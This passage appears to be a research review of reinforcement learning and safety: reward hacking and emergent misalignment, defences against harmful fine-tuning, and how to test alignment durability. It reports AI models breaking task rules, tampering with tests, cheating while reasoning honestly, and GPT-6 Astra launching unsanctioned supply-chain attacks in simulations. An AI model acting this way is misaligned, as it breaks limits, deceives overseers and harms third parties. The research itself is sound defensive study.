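In some tasks a model can get more useful work done by breaking the rules. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, built such tasks for Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model. In one, the model had to complete a set of jobs using its own computer and an outside service. The instructions limited how many requests it could send to the service, but nothing enforced the limit. The model could meet the basic goal within the limit, but it could finish more jobs by exceeding it. Shen checked that some rule-breaking plan would always score higher than the best plan that obeyed the rules.

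Shen trained one version of the model with a reward for completed work and another with the same reward minus a penalty for any violation. A violation counted as profitable if it earned more than any rule-abiding plan could. Work scores range from 0 to 1.

| Measure | Before RL | Reward for work only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts with any violation | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Attempts with a profitable violation | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
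| Work done under the limit | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Work done when extra requests were allowed | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

A developer who checked only the model's work would have seen a clear improvement, even though the model was now breaking an explicit rule in three quarters of its attempts. The penalty prevented most of these violations, and the model was still more productive than before when it was allowed to use the extra requests.

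The penalty has to be larger than the advantage of cheating. If the best rule-breaking plan scores 0.9 and the best honest one scores 0.7, the penalty has to exceed 0.2. Shen used a penalty of 1. This approach depends on detecting violations automatically, which Shen could do because the tasks recorded every relevant action. When Shen added the penalty only after a model had learned to break the rules, violations fell but did not stop.

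Such conflicts can do damage even when most training tasks don't contain them. When a quarter of the tasks rewarded rule-breaking, the model committed profitable violations in 18.8% of its attempts, compared with 81.3% after the same amount of training on tasks that all rewarded it. Longer training on the mixture raised the rate to 97.9%. These results may help explain why the Amazon researchers found so little harm after short training on problems that gave the model no reason to misbehave.

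Some violations appeared in tasks where the original model had committed none in 36 attempts. So few attempts can miss a violation that was already possible but rare, so these results don't establish that RL created the behaviour. Shen's experiments also measured obedience to a task's rules, not refusals, so they don't show whether training made the model more willing to help with a crime.

### From cheating to wider misbehaviour

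A checkable reward can still be cheated because it usually checks only the result. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that sound reasoning and a lucky guess with an invented explanation can earn the same score. In coding tasks, a model may also be able to interfere with the tests.

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat in this way also misbehaved in tests unrelated to coding. The models had been trained by RL on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. According to Eshuijs and colleagues, the misbehaviour extended to realistic tasks in which the model acted as an agent. The measures that worked against it included more varied safety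 training and inoculation prompting, in which the trainer tells the model during training to misbehave. The idea is that a model that cheats because it was told to is less likely to misbehave when nobody has asked it to.

Outside researchers could not check this directly because Anthropic's models and training tasks are not public. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open-weight models, two from the Olmo 3 family and OpenAI's two gpt-oss models. They used programming problems with three deliberate loopholes in the scoring. In one version, the prompt described the loopholes and told the model not to use them. In another, they first trained the model on about 70,000 invented documents, such as news articles and blog posts, that described the loopholes.

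All four models learned to cheat when the prompt described the loopholes, but only the Olmo models did after training on the documents. The wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. The table gives results for the Olmo models trained on the documents, with two runs each. The overall rate combines several tests, including one in which the model could frame a colleague.

| Model | Overall misbehaviour | Framed a colleague |
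|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | 12.8% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | 10.0% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | 6.3% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | 5.7% | 15% |

Most of the increase came from the test about the colleague. To separate the effect of cheating from the effect of RL itself, Golechha and colleagues also trained models on the same problems with the loopholes closed. The Olmo 32B model that learned to cheat misbehaved clearly more than this comparison model. The difference was less certain for Olmo 7B, partly because its comparison model also misbehaved slightly more after training, even though it had not learned to cheat. The larger gpt-oss model cheated when the prompt described the loopholes, but its misbehaviour barely increased.

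The invented documents may have caused some of the misbehaviour. In Olmo 32B and the larger gpt-oss model, training on them raised the overall rate of misbehaviour before any RL, which MacDiarmid and colleagues had not seen in their own model. The open-model results therefore support a weaker claim than Anthropic's: learning to cheat sometimes leads to wider misbehaviour, and how much seems to depend on the model and its earlier training.

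That earlier training can accidentally include examples of cheating. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez, 2026) gave models number puzzles that they could either solve or pass by tampering with the test. When just 1% of the SFT examples showed tampering, the models learned to do it, and RL then made it more common and spread it to other kinds of task. A developer who trains a new model on an older model's answers could pass on such cheating without noticing.

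Cheating can also be hard to see in a model's reasoning. In some of Golechha and colleagues' runs, the model tried to solve the problem honestly in its written reasoning, then cheated in its answer. This happened more often with a strong KL penalty, perhaps because the penalty kept the reasoning close to its original style while the reward changed the final answer. Wider misbehaviour can be hidden too. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common remedies may only confine it to particular contexts.

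## Can safety training be made to survive further training?

Several methods make safety training harder to undo, but in independent tests none has reliably kept a model refusing harmful requests once an attacker could change its weights. Two newer defences against harmful RL did very well in their developers' own tests. A company that keeps a model on its own servers has more options, because it can inspect or alter any further training. For some dangers, the most durable protection so far has been to leave the dangerous knowledge out of the pretraining data.

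*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) sorts defences by whether they change the model before its release, intervene during further training, or repair the model afterwards. A training service can use all three kinds. Someone who downloads the weights can leave out the last two, so an open-weight model has only the protection its developer built in before release.

### Defences built for supervised fine-tuning

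During safety training, T-Vaccine disturbs the activations in the layers that matter most for safety. This imitates the effect of harmful SFT, so that the model learns to keep refusing despite it. As *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) points out, such methods are attractive because the provider prepares a single hardened model before any customer starts training.

In Liu and colleagues' tests on Llama-3-8B, T-Vaccine protected less against harmful RL than against harmful SFT, but it stopped neither. Before any harmful training, it cut the attack success rate from 1.79% to 0.50%. After harmful SFT on their 64 prompts, the rate was 14.68 percentage points lower with T-Vaccine than without it, but after harmful RL it was only 6.70 points lower. Without a defence, the rates were 84.3% after SFT and 96.9% after RL, so with T-Vaccine they would have stayed near 70% and 90%.

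Liu and colleagues repeated the test with 100 harmful and 900 harmless examples. T-Vaccine lowered the rate for SFT by 5.98 points, while the rate for RL rose by 0.80 points. They conclude that mixing in safe data can strengthen harmful RL, but that rise amounts to only about seven of the 820 test replies and could easily be due to chance.

SafeLoRA modifies a model after further training. It projects the weight changes from that training onto a set of directions associated with safety, which removes the part of each change that points elsewhere. One version corrects a fixed number of weight matrices, and another corrects every matrix whose change departs too far from the safe directions.

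| Defence | Mean harm grade after SFT | After RL | Accuracy after SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.81 | 4.96 | 66.1% | 80.9% |
| SafeLoRA, fixed number | 4.49 | 4.68 | 65.7% | 79.3% |
| SafeLoRA, threshold | 3.12 | 3.33 | 72.5% | 79.6% |

The threshold version of SafeLoRA lowered the mean grade by 1.69 after SFT and 1.63 after RL, which doesn't support Liu and colleagues' claim that both defences are substantially less effective against RL. It also reduced the RL-trained model's accuracy only slightly. But with a mean grade of 3.33 out of 5, the model still gives a good deal of harmful help, and an attacker who holds the weights would have no reason to apply SafeLoRA.

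Rosati and colleagues had raised the problem earlier, in *Defending against reverse preference attacks is difficult* (2024), which they later retitled *Evaluating defences against unsafe feedback in RLHF*. Liu and colleagues cite it as finding that defences against harmful SFT often fail against RL. Feng and colleagues describe its experiments as preliminary, but their larger comparison gave the same result.

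### How durable are safeguards on open-weight models?

Researchers who propose a defence usually test it themselves, and later tests by others have often been less favourable. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR, which trains a model against simulated attacks. Its developers tried 26 variations of harmful SFT in biosecurity alone. They concluded that progress on tamper resistance was possible, but warned that the protection varied when an attack differed from those simulated in training. According to *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), two other groups then found that TAR gave weak protection against further training and damaged the model's fluency and other abilities.

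Hossain and colleagues ran the broadest independent test. They applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five with extra defences, and tried up to 40 settings for each combination of model and attack. They measured harm with the StrongREJECT evaluator. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test, which excluded models that stopped refusing but were no longer useful.

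Every model reached a harm score above 0.74 under its most effective attack. Larger models were no safer in a smaller set of tests, where a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 0.88 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model reached 0.93. Even training on harmless data raised the scores somewhat.

The researchers also rebuilt seven defences and applied each to three models. Four of the defences left the average harm score under malicious attack within 0.04 of the undefended score on both chat models tested. T-Vaccine cut the Llama models' general knowledge scores from between 38% and 46% to less than 10%, and the average harm score under attack was still at least 0.70. TAR lowered the average harm score for Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.85 to 0.79 but had no effect on the other two models. The version of this model released by TAR's developers scored 18% on the knowledge test before any attack,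 compared with about 45% for the original, partly because it often ignored the required answer format.

*Safety Anchor* (2026) offers an explanation for such failures. Many defences try to hold a model's weights or activations near their safe values, but a large network has so many parameters that further training can still make the model harmful through changes the defence doesn't block.

Some defences did help against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. One of them, Booster, simulates harmful training steps and reduces their effect. After Hossain and colleagues tuned its settings, it lowered the harm score from 0.56 to 0.07 on one Qwen model. Such a defence could be useful to a training service that filters out most harmful data and limits how long customers can train. It would not protect downloaded weights, because the attacker decides how much training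 to do.

Papers on new defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred at most, according to a review cited by Hossain and colleagues. *TamperBench* did not include RL attacks, so its results do not directly show how well defences designed for RL work.

### Giving RL nothing to choose between

GRPO learns only from differences in reward between answers to the same prompt, so harmful RL would have nothing to reinforce in a model that gave the same refusal every time. If a model gives one fixed refusal 90% of the time, 34% of groups of four answers will include at least one different answer. If it gives that refusal 99.9% of the time, only 0.4% of groups will.

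Cao's defence, Reward Neutralization, uses RL to teach the model very short refusals. It gives the highest reward to refusals that contain as little information as possible, and any explanation lowers the score, even if the model still declines. This prevents an attacker's reward from giving partial credit to refusals that include advice. In Cao's example about WiFi passwords, such a refusal was the first step towards compliance.

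Cao trained each model on 60 to 80 prompts per type of harm, then attacked it with 200 steps of harmful RL on new prompts. The table gives the final harm scores out of 10.

| Model | Undefended | With Reward Neutralization |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 9.0 | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 | 2.0 |
| Ministral-8B | 7.3 | 0.0 |

These differences are large, but a low harm score doesn't prove that the defended models still refuse properly. Late in the attack, one of them answered a request about making a toxic gas with harmless gibberish: "As a responsible Bulletin Premiere Saved." Qwen's score was still rising, from 0.1 at step 50 to 2.0 at step 200, so a longer attack might have raised it further. Cao covered only biochemical hazards and cybercrime, and did not report how the defence affected the models' ordinary abilities, whether customers could still train the model for legitimate purposes, or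 how well the defence worked against an attacker who knew about it.

Feng and colleagues developed the same idea further in Token Buncher. They measured the variety in a model's answers by entropy, calculated at each token as

H = −Σ p ln p

where p is the probability of each possible next token. If two tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 0.69. If one has a probability of 99% and the other 1%, it is 0.06. The researchers prove that the size of an RL update cannot exceed a constant times the square root of the average entropy. Because of the square root, cutting the entropy to a hundredth of its value lowers this limit only to a tenth, so the entropy has to come very close to zero.

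Their first attempt lowered the entropy directly on a set of harmful prompts. With this defence, Qwen2.5-7B still gave harmful replies to 42.5% of StrongREJECT requests after harmful RL, compared with 78.6% without it. The model's answers to some of the attacker's prompts still varied enough for RL to find harmful answers.

The researchers therefore used RL for the defence too, rewarding low entropy. The model writes its own answers during this training, so it produces some of the rare ones that the first method missed, and RL can then suppress them. On harmless prompts, they instead rewarded staying close to the original model.

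Token Buncher also protects against an attacker who partly succeeds. For harmful prompts, it trains the model to give 99% of the probability to the next token of its refusal and spread the other 1% at random over the rest of the vocabulary. If harmful RL pushes probability away from the refusal, it mostly amplifies this noise, and the answers become incoherent.

The table compares Token Buncher with four defences built for SFT, all on Qwen2.5-7B. RepNoise tries to remove information about harmful content from the model's activations. CTRAP and SEAM are meant to make a model lose its general abilities if someone trains it to do harm. The first two columns give results after harmful RL with GRPO, and the last two show each defence's side effects before any attack.

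| Defence | Harmful replies, StrongREJECT | Hazardous knowledge | School mathematics | Safe requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 65% | 89% | 98% |
| RepNoise | 75% | 62% | 77% | 44% |
| CTRAP | 69% | 53% | 60% | 80% |
| Booster | 57% | 39% | 69% | 76% |
| SEAM | 72% | 53% | 36% | 60% |
| Token Buncher | 0.3% | 8% | 88% | 96% |

Token Buncher kept the rate of harmful replies below 2% in all three models, on both sets of harmful requests and against four RL algorithms. Without a defence, the same attacks produced rates of 43% to 86%. The older defences stopped little of the attack, and whatever protection they gave was gone within 50 training steps. They also damaged the model much more than Token Buncher did.

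Legitimate training still worked on Qwen2.5-3B, the smaller model that Feng and colleagues tested. The defended model learned a number puzzle by SFT and school mathematics by RL about as well as the undefended version. When they then applied harmful RL, fewer than 1% of its replies were harmful, so ordinary training had not removed the defence. Scores on a test of creative thinking barely changed, although less varied answers might have lowered them.

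They also tested the defence against attackers who knew about it and adapted to it. When these attackers used only RL, the rate of harmful replies stayed below 4% for most requests, but was about 14% for requests very unlike those in the defensive training. Adding some requests of that kind to the defensive training lowered the rate to 0.5% or less. The developer of an open-weight model has to anticipate such requests, because it cannot update copies already downloaded.

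Token Buncher is the strongest defence against harmful RL in these experiments, but an attacker with the weights can also use other methods. When Feng and colleagues combined harmful RL with harmful SFT, the defended model could become about as harmful as an undefended one, though it lost much of its general ability. They warn against treating their method as a "silver bullet". They also ran all of these tests themselves, and the history of TAR is a reason to wait for independent tests.

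### Testing a customer's reward

A company that sells RL as a service can look for an attack while it is happening, because it generates the answers and updates the weights itself. Huang and colleagues use this in their defence, Bait.

The company first trains a harmful model of its own. During a customer's training, it replaces a few of the answers in a group with answers from this model and asks the customer's reward function to score them all, without revealing which ones it planted. It then calculates

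δ = mean reward of planted answers − mean reward of other answers

If δ is zero or more, the company reverses the sign of the rewards for that group, so the update discourages what the customer rewarded. For example, if the planted answers to a request about fraud score 8 and the model's refusals score 1, δ is 7 and the company reverses the rewards. In a card game, correct answers should score higher than planted ones, so δ is negative and training continues normally. The customer's model doesn't learn from the planted answers because they aren't used in the update.

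Early in training, Bait raised false alarms on about three quarters of the harmless groups. When a model has not yet won any games, every answer scores zero, so δ is zero and Bait treats the reward as suspect. These false alarms did little damage, because the model learns nothing from a group whose rewards are all equal, whether or not the company reverses them.

Huang and colleagues tested Bait with a fifth of the training tasks drawn from harmful prompts. The scores below are averages over three runs.

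| Legitimate task | Harm score, undefended | With Bait | Task success, undefended | With Bait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | 28.6 | 6.8 | 91.9% | 95.7% |
| Simulated household | 59.4 | 14.5 | 50.1% | 49.1% |
| Online shopping | 61.1 | 22.0 | 62.0% | 61.1% |

In the card game, the final harm score was almost the same as the 6.75 measured before training. The protection was less reliable in the other two tasks, where harm scores varied widely between runs. Customers' legitimate training was largely unaffected, but the company needed 3.8% more training time and 46.7% more graphics memory, mostly to run the model that writes the planted answers.

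The researchers also prove a limit on how often Bait will miss a harmful reward:

2 exp(−nβ² / 2C²)

Here n is the number of planted answers or the number of other answers, whichever is smaller. β is the expected gap in reward between the two kinds of answer, and C is the largest possible reward. With six planted answers among 24 and a gap of 7 on a ten-point scale, the limit is about 46%. In the card-game experiment, Bait missed fewer than 10% of harmful groups, so the experiment is better evidence for the method than the proof is.

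Huang and colleagues designed one attack that a customer who knows how Bait works could use, and it did not make the model significantly more harmful. They left other such attacks to future work. They also had to test the defence on their own system, with models of up to 8 billion parameters, because Tinker does not let customers change the steps that Bait alters.

Bait detects rewards that favour openly harmful answers. It might miss a reward that causes harm less directly, such as the user approval that taught models to give bad advice in Eshuijs and colleagues' experiments. It also can't protect downloaded weights, because an attacker who runs the training can leave out the planted answers.

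### Can a damaged model be repaired?

*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, says repair methods treat the effects of harmful training as reversible damage. The main evidence that harmful RL may not be reversible comes from Liu and colleagues, who tried to repair the attacked Llama-3-8B by retraining it on the same 64 prompts with the rewards reversed. Its attack success rate fell only from 96.86% to 96.48%. The same method cut the rate for the DeepSeek model, which had no dedicated safety training, from 29.05% to 0.36% with almost no loss of accuracy.

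The quality of Llama's answers to ordinary open-ended questions fell from 7.73 to 2.73 out of 10 during the repair. Sixty-four prompts were enough to destroy safety alignment but not to restore it, which Liu and colleagues call a fundamental asymmetry.

The comparison involves two different models, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the attack. The DeepSeek model already gave many answers that were not fully harmful, so RL had plenty to reinforce. Llama gave few such answers, but their rarity can't fully explain the difference, because harmful RL had started from a model that gave fully harmful answers only 1.79% of the time. Llama had also learned to comply with these same 64 prompts over 100 passes, so refusals were probably even rarer during the repair training than in the test.

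The reported results also contain an error. If 96.48% of the replies earned the top grade of 5, the mean grade could not be lower than 4.86, yet the paper reports 4.67. Llama was clearly still very harmful, but the exact figures are unreliable. The collapse in its ordinary answers suggests that the repair training went badly wrong in this run, so the result doesn't show that repair is impossible.

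Kabir and Tiganj's results suggest that much of a model's safety training remains after harmful RL. Reminding their RL-trained models to consider safety still made the answers much less harmful. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) cites other work suggesting that models can still represent safety-related information while giving harmful answers. This evidence covers more models than the single failed repair and fits several other measurements, so it deserves more weight. It does not prove that a lasting repair is possible, because the reminder only affects answers to prompts that include it.

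A better repair, which Liu and colleagues did not try, might begin with SFT on refusals so that RL has something to reinforce. Clay and colleagues started with SFT to teach a model a film quotation that RL alone could not elicit.

Repair is most useful to developers who have accidentally weakened a model's safety through ordinary training and want to keep what the model learned. A training service that detects an attack doesn't need repair, because it can discard the damaged model and go back to its original copy. Someone who deliberately removed the refusals from downloaded weights won't want to restore them.

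### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A model trained to refuse harmful requests still has the knowledge it withholds. O'Brien and colleagues tried to prevent models from learning such knowledge in the first place. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, after removing text that could help someone make a biological weapon. They used a list of keywords to flag suspect documents. In one version they removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining text. In another they had a small classifier check the documents flagged in the last stage of pretraining and restored those it judged safe. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

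The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions that measure knowledge related to biological threats but aren't dangerous themselves. Models can often guess the right option without knowing the subject, and in this test the longest answer was correct 46% of the time. When the researchers used a format that prevented such guessing, the filtered models scored about the same as chance. They still did as well as the unfiltered model on subjects unrelated to biology.

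O'Brien and colleagues also tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by training them on about 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models were more than ten times as resistant to this training as models with the best earlier safeguards. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's activations when it processes harmful text. It quickly stopped working during further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles, but the same training did not change the filtered models' scores on the biology questions.

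However, a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models answered well. Adding circuit breaking made the models less able to use the passage, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the information. The researchers suggest that a company hosting its own filtered model could make use of this weakness by connecting the model to a database of sensitive biology for trusted users only.

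They didn't test harmful RL. It should struggle to teach the missing facts, because a model has to produce a correct answer before a reward can reinforce it. A filtered model that stopped refusing might therefore make up answers, as Kabir and Tiganj's models did when asked about things that don't exist. But a judge with knowledge of the subject that gave partial credit could pass on some of the missing knowledge through its scores, so this needs an experiment.

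Filtering also has to happen before or during pretraining, so a developer can't add it to a finished model. O'Brien and colleagues noted that several leading developers had mentioned filtering their pretraining data, but none had published precisely what they removed or how they checked that it worked. Filtering can only help with harms that depend on specialised knowledge. Any model that can write a convincing news article can also write a fake one, and no filter could remove that ability without making the model much less useful.

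## How should alignment be verified if it can be trained away?

Testers should measure how much training it takes to make a model harmful, as well as how often the released version refuses. If a model gives harmful answers after harmful RL, its refusals were fragile, but this does not prove that it had harmful aims all along. Common safety benchmarks are poor predictors of how a model will behave after further training. Stronger tests exist, though each measures something narrower than alignment.

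### Does compliance reveal a hidden aim?

If a model refuses harmful requests before harmful RL and complies afterwards, that does not show it was never aligned, because training can overwrite good dispositions as well as bad ones. Clay and colleagues used RL to make Qwen2-7B produce a film quotation 99.9% of the time, which does not mean the model already tended to quote that film. Harmful SFT by Feng and colleagues cut Qwen2.5-7B's school mathematics score from 89% to 33%, although the model could plainly do mathematics before the training.

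Training can also restore refusals. In *Safety Misalignment Against Large Language Models*, Gong, Ran and colleagues removed refusals from chat models with 7 billion parameters, then restored them by training each model to represent harmful requests as the original had. This kept working through several rounds of removal and repair, which suggests that the latest training does not always reveal a model's true character.

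The strength of the evidence depends on how often a model without harmful aims would also comply. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden harmful aim. Suppose also that 98% of models with such an aim would comply after 200 steps of harmful RL, and so would 95% of models without one. If the model complies, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of a hidden aim:

(0.20 × 0.98) / (0.20 × 0.98 + 0.80 × 0.95) ≈ 0.205

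The evaluator has learned almost nothing. Now suppose the model complies after only five steps, and that 60% of models with a hidden aim do this, compared with 10% of those without one. The probability that the model has a hidden aim then rises from 20% to 60%.

These figures are invented. To estimate real ones, researchers could apply harmful RL to models with planted behaviours, such as the 56 that Sheshadri and colleagues built, and to ordinary versions of the same models. Hubinger and colleagues had already shown in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that a planted behaviour could survive later safety training.

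### The case for the stronger conclusion

People expect values to withstand some pressure. We wouldn't call an employee honest if one small bonus for a lie made her lie to everyone from then on. Training GPT-OSS-20B on one request for a fake news article, without showing it any harmful answers, was enough to make it help with malware and fraud. Liu and colleagues also found that harmful RL changed their models' outputs less than harmful SFT did, as if RL had only slightly strengthened a tendency that was already there. On this view, the habit of refusing harmful requests that safety training gave these models is too weak to call a value.

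Much of this argument is right. A developer whose model fails this easily should not claim that it is deeply committed to avoiding harm. But a weak commitment to refusing is different from an aim to do harm, and these tests could not detect such an aim because every request asked for harm.

The comparison with the employee also fails. A bonus gives her a reason to lie, and she decides how to respond. In RL, the training algorithm uses the reward to change the model's weights, even if the model has no information about the reward. The changed model may have dispositions that the original did not.

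Unrequested harm that appeared after very little training, such as sabotage in an ordinary coding task, would be stronger evidence of a hidden aim than the spread from fake news to malware. Losing a general habit of refusal would also cause that spread.

Even then, researchers would need a control to separate what training revealed from what it taught. Abliteration can serve as one, because it removes refusals without rewarding anything. In Kabir and Tiganj's tests, abliteration made Llama-3.1-8B comply about as often as RL did, but it did not make the model more likely to answer questions about things that don't exist. RL had therefore probably taught that behaviour.

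Another control would reward a copy of the model for an odd but harmless behaviour that is initially as rare as the harmful one. If both became common equally quickly, the speed would show how easily the model learns rather than a tendency towards harm.

### What refusal benchmarks measure

A refusal benchmark measures how often one version of a model declines a fixed set of requests, as graded by a particular judge. This is useful because most people use the released version and many ask plainly. In a blog post about its one-prompt experiment, Microsoft says that current alignment methods meaningfully reduce harmful outputs in many real deployments, and that it is not arguing they are ineffective.

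Wallace and colleagues identify one main flaw in these benchmarks for open-weight models: they cover only the released version, which a determined attacker can train further. In *Illusory Safety*, Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of further training on GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 model. The first three were the strongest models that their developers then allowed customers to train. Before further training, all four refused almost every request on StrongREJECT, and the highest harmfulness score was 6%. After harmful SFT, all four scored above 80%, so their initial refusal rates did not indicate how harmful they could become.

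A refusal benchmark consists of harmful requests, so it cannot detect a model that gives dangerous advice to someone who asked for ordinary help.

### Do safety benchmarks predict behaviour after RL?

Eshuijs and colleagues trained 11 chat models to please simulated users, then checked whether seven safety benchmarks could have predicted which models would learn to exploit those users. The table shows how scores on three of the benchmarks correlate by rank with exploitation during RL, and includes general capability for comparison. A higher benchmark score means a safer model, so a good predictor would have a strongly negative correlation.

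| Score before RL | Therapy | Advice | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy benchmark | +0.31 | −0.87 | −0.57 |
| Discrimination benchmark | −0.64 | +0.57 | +0.65 |
| Jailbreak benchmark | −0.09 | +0.07 | +0.21 |
| General capability | −0.63 | +0.90 | +0.76 |

Resistance to jailbreaks, the closest of these to a refusal test, had almost no relation to later exploitation. The four benchmarks not shown had correlations between −0.28 and +0.44, none statistically significant.

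The sycophancy benchmark measures how readily a model adopts a user's stated opinion. It strongly predicted exploitation in the advice setting, where models had to infer from a user's writing style that the user wanted approval. But general capability was a slightly better predictor. Earlier research had found that larger models are more sycophantic, so the benchmark may partly have been measuring capability.

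Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that sycophancy was the only useful benchmark, although the discrimination benchmark also had statistically significant correlations with exploitation in two settings. A safer discrimination score went with less exploitation in therapy but more in politics, so a developer could not use the score without already knowing how the setting would affect the model. With only 11 models and 21 correlations between benchmarks and exploitation, about one correlation would probably look significant by chance.

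The models' behaviour before RL was no better a guide to their behaviour afterwards. Larger models initially exploited users slightly less in all three settings, with correlations between −0.43 and −0.54 that could be due to chance. After RL, larger models were still safer in the therapy setting but clearly worse in the other two. The probability a model assigned to harmful answers before RL did not predict the outcome either.

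The study covered models of up to 14 billion parameters and a reward that allowed harm without requiring it. Some benchmarks might better predict how a model responds to harmful RL, which rewards harm directly.

### How much training does it take?

A more direct test is to train copies of a model towards harm and measure how quickly they fail. The tester first chooses a failure threshold, such as harmful answers to at least half of the test requests. The result is the number of training steps a copy takes to first reach that threshold.

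In this invented example, two models each refuse 99% of harmful requests before training.

| Steps of harmful RL | Model A, harmful answers | Model B, harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 30% | 1% |
| 20 | 70% | 3% |
| 40 | 90% | 12% |
| 80 | 95% | 50% |
| 160 | 96% | 93% |

If the rate rises steadily between measurements, model A reaches 50% after about 15 steps and model B after 80. A tester who looked only at the first or last row would think the models were about equally safe. Real models can also differ this way. Cao found that Qwen2.5-7B lost its refusals much more slowly than Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B.

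How much the difference matters depends on who controls the training. If a training service tested customers' models every 20 steps, model A would already give harmful answers to 70% of requests at the first check, but the service could stop model B's training before it lost most of its refusals. The difference might be trivial for someone who had downloaded the weights, since 80 steps would cost about $27 if 15 cost $5.

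The result may also apply to only one kind of training. Suppose harmful SFT brings model A to 50% after 60 steps and model B after five, and a step takes the same effort with either method. An attacker would then choose RL for model A and SFT for model B, so model B would be easier to break. Testers should therefore try several methods and report the one that works with the least effort. Hossain and colleagues found that the most damaging method usually combined fine-tuning with a jailbreak, so testing with RL alone could overstate a model's durability.

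Results from different studies are hard to compare. O'Brien and colleagues compiled earlier tests of safeguards against training on dangerous biology. The tests differed in their models, data and training settings, and one paper that reported extensive attacks did not give the number of examples or steps. Their comparison used the length of the training runs, which can differ from the amount of training a successful attack needed. A steps-to-failure figure would be more useful if testers also reported how many answers the model wrote at each step and what the training cost.

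### Testing the most dangerous version

Before an open release, a developer can try to make its model as harmful as a realistic attacker could. For gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They compared the harmfully trained model with others that anyone could already download, because the decision to release gpt-oss depended partly on how much danger it would add. They did not give the other models the same harmful training, so the comparison may have overstated that added danger.

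Murphy and colleagues would extend this kind of testing to every model that customers can train, whether open or closed. They call it an "evil twin" evaluation. Developers would test a model both before and after adding safety measures, attack it with several kinds of further training, and assess its risk by assuming it will help with any request as well as it can. That assumption is a sensible basis for deciding whether to release weights, which cannot be taken back, though it is too pessimistic as a description of ordinary use.

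A test result can also go out of date when someone adapts the model. Microsoft advises teams to run safety tests alongside the usual capability tests whenever they train a model further or build it into a larger system. Teams can't assume that a new version will be as durable as the old one. Hossain and colleagues compared base models with their post-trained versions and found that resistance to tampering differed in opposite directions in Llama-3 and Qwen3.

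Internal probes could help with retesting if testers place them well. In the models that Cao, Lyu and colleagues trained by SFT, the harm signal weakened mainly just before the answer, so a probe there might give early warning of lost refusals. Testers would first have to check whether this also works after RL.

Testers can also switch off a model's safeguards and measure what it can do. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test in which the institute disabled the cyber safeguards of two OpenAI models and asked them to break into Zero Energy, a simulated company network. The institute had not planted any route into the network. Both models succeeded in every completed run without human help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

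Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra made 12 attempts. The quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing. A setup error gave the model a head start, and no security team defended the network. The test shows what an attacker might gain by getting past the safeguards, but not how hard it would be to get past them. The institute notes that the results do not describe the models as the public uses them.

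### Misuse and the model's own conduct

The Zero Energy test is mainly about misuse, because the testers asked for the attack. A model's own values matter more when it attacks a target that nobody asked it to attack. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports such a test, prompted by real incidents in which AI systems had attacked targets outside their assigned tests. The institute gave GPT-6 Astra simulated cybersecurity evaluations and turned off the classifiers that normally block unauthorised attacks, to see what the model would attempt.

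In 29.2% of UK AISI simulations, GPT-6 Astra went outside its task to mount supply-chain attacks, which compromise software that other systems depend on (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). In some cases it created fake identities and submitted malicious code to simulated open-source projects. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 attempted such attacks less often.

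These attacks are better evidence about a model's own conduct than compliance after harmful RL, because nobody requested them. They still do not prove a lasting wish to do harm, since the model may have been trying too hard to finish its task. Other language models also simulated the environment, and a model might act differently on real systems.

The two kinds of risk can also occur separately. A model with excellent judgement could be very dangerous if anyone could train that judgement away. Training-to-failure tests can reveal this danger, but they may miss deception by a model that is hard to retrain.

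### Limits of training-based tests

Good tests of this kind require a lot of grading. If a tester tries four training methods, runs each three times and checks the model at six points with 500 requests, the judge has to grade 36,000 answers for a single model. Fewer requests would reduce the grading but make the results less precise. With only 100 at each point, a measured rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. Model B's true figure could then be anywhere from about 70 to 100 steps, instead of the measured 80, even before allowing for differences between runs.

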